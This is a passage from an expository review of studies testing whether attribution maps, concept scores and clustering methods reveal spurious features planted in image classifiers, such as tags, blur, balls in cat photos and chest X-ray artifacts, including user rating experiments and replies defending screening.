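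| Comparison | Tag, other three methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, other three methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased network's map and the planted area | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Biased and normal networks, images without the feature | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Biased and normal networks, images with the feature | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

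The first row shows that the maps located a tag fairly well but not a blurred background. The third row suggests a risk of false alarms, because when an image contained a tag, the normal network's map looked moderately similar to the biased network's, even though the normal network didn't rely on the tag. Guided Backpropagation scored highest for locating the tag, but it also had the highest similarity in the third row.

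Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that someone who sees only images without the feature would get no warning. The scores support this less clearly. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. The scores don't measure whether a person would recognise the difference as a sign of bias. Two normal networks might also produce different maps, and the table has no score for such a pair.

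Concept activation vectors had a similar limitation. They revealed reliance on tags and stripes when the user tested for them, but the scores for other concepts gave no sign of a problem. The researchers also tried ACE, which proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. Its segmentation step picked out the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

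Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. Only one of the two groups knew about possible spurious features. The table gives median ratings from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What people saw | Normal, not told | Biased, not told | Normal, told | Biased, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
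| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the possible features and saw concept scores gave the biased classifiers a median rating below 3, and a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying the classifier. The maps may still have had some effect, because people who saw them rated biased classifiers one point lower than normal ones, whether or not they knew what to look for.

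### A ball beside every cat

*Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* tested maps in a simpler setting in 2021. The researchers added a ball at a random position to every cat photograph and none of the dog photographs. In a second dataset, they placed apples only in front of apple trees and other fruit on various backgrounds. Networks trained on these images lost 17 to 25 percentage points of accuracy on images without the planted link, which confirmed that the networks relied on that link.

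The main measure was the share of a map's relevance that fell inside a marked area:

relevance mass accuracy = relevance inside the area / relevance in the whole image

Across four map methods and two architectures, the share on the cat fell from 0.7–0.9 in normal networks to 0.2–0.5 in biased ones. The share on the ball rose from 0.05–0.1 to 0.3–0.8, a statistically significant increase in every case. Someone has to mark the ball in advance, so the measure tests the maps and doesn't search for unknown biases. SpRAy might have had trouble with this dataset even though the maps were good, because the ball had no fixed position.

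More surprisingly, removing the dog from the dog photographs made no difference to the more strongly biased network's score, even though most of the relevance lay on the dog. The researchers replaced the most relevant parts of each image with random pixels, step by step, and recorded the average drop in the score. For this network, it was 0.67 for cats with LRP and 0.00 for dogs.

The researchers suggest that the network based its decisions almost entirely on the ball. If so, it answered "dog" whenever there was no ball, and a map cannot highlight an object that isn't in the image. Someone who saw only the dog maps would have thought the network recognised dogs. Bender and colleagues list this among the general weaknesses of attribution maps, along with sensitivity to an object's size or to the image's overall colours.

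### Tags, lines and covered corners on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested a wider range of methods on classifiers that detect enlarged hearts in CheXpert, the chest X-ray collection that Ibrahim and colleagues also used. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart. They altered the test images in the same proportion, so accuracy did not reveal the bias. At 100%, the classifiers' AUC was almost 1.

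For each test image, the researchers took the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution scores and measured how much of the planted feature they covered. They also measured how much the attribution map changed when they added the feature. They used only images where adding it changed the prediction, up to 100 per test. This ensures that the feature mattered for those images, but it left some tests at 100% with no images.

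SHAP, which estimates the contribution of each region by hiding regions in different combinations, was the best method for an ordinary network. It worked extremely well for tags but poorly for the bright lines. Sun and colleagues think this is because SHAP scores whole blocks of pixels, and a small tag can fit inside one block. Attri-Net, a classifier that produces maps as part of its decision, gave the most balanced results and was the only method that made the lines clearly visible.

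Guided Backpropagation highlighted about the same amount of the planted feature whether or not the network relied on it. This agrees with the false alarms Adebayo and colleagues found. It also helps explain why the method had seemed so good at locating a known tag, since a method that highlights every conspicuous object will highlight a planted one too.

The size of a feature also affects the coverage score. The test counts only a tenth of the pixels, so a map with random scores would cover about 10% of any feature, and a feature that filled a fifth of the image could never score above 50%. Scores for a small tag and a large dark area are therefore not directly comparable.

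### Different readers see different patterns

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested how people interpret the output of slice discovery algorithms, which find groups of images that a model seems to do badly on. When several people looked at the same group, they formed different hypotheses about what its images had in common.

People could also find a description that fitted most of the images in a group without finding the cause of the errors. Suppose 16 of the 20 misclassified photographs in a group show a dog on grass. "Dogs on grass" describes the group well, but the model may do well on thousands of other dogs on grass and fail only when the dog is partly hidden. The study therefore warns against judging an algorithm by how many images in a group match a common description.

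This warning also applies to GEBI, since Mikołajczyk and colleagues judged its clusters largely by whether they grouped framed pictures together. An auditor could make use of disagreement by asking several people to interpret each cluster separately and then testing all their suggestions. The slice discovery study recommends exploring a similar approach.

### Replies in defence of screening

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that explanations contain more information about unknown biases than people can see. For each planted feature, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal networks on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to distinguish biased from normal networks, using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

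On one dataset, the classifier identified biased networks from their attribution maps with 98.7% to 100% accuracy. It did nearly as well on images that lacked the planted feature and came from unaffected classes. On another dataset, its accuracy ranged from 71.7% to 83.1%. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier similarity scores. Maps of random noise scored 0.965 for locating a planted stripe, compared with 1.000 for perfect maps. Nobody told their own classifier where to look, but it had learned from 70 networks with the same planted feature, and auditors don't have such examples. The experiment shows that bias leaves traces in the maps, but not how to recognise them without such examples.

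Delzer and Bender argue for using deeper layers. Background texture and colour cast cover the same pixels, so a map of the image can't separate them, but a deeper layer may represent them in different channels. This could help find shortcuts such as the coloured digits that SpRAy missed in 2019. Concept-level maps from CRP are based on the same reasoning and trace the relevance of one channel at a time.

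Both ideas are plausible, but Delzer and Bender used CRP and tried several layers in their tests, so the failures with gender and watermarks occurred despite these improvements. Deeper layers also make the results harder to interpret, because a user can't view their scores as a heat map on the photograph and has to work out what a cluster means mainly from the images in it.

A more modest defence of screening is that it only needs to suggest hypotheses. Then a cluster can be useful even if half its labels are wrong, and a false alarm wastes only the time needed for an insertion test. Adebayo and colleagues' results fit this use of screening, since explanations worked best for visible features that the user already suspected. To confirm such a suspicion, they advise computing maps for images that contain the feature and for the class linked to it.

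The black bars and background colours in Delzer and Bender's clusters would also count as useful leads rather than failures. But the biases that screening misses are still a problem. For four of the five datasets, SpRAy at least partly separated the intended feature in one or more versions, but it never did so for gender. The researchers knew each time what they were looking for, so an auditor without that knowledge would probably find fewer biases.
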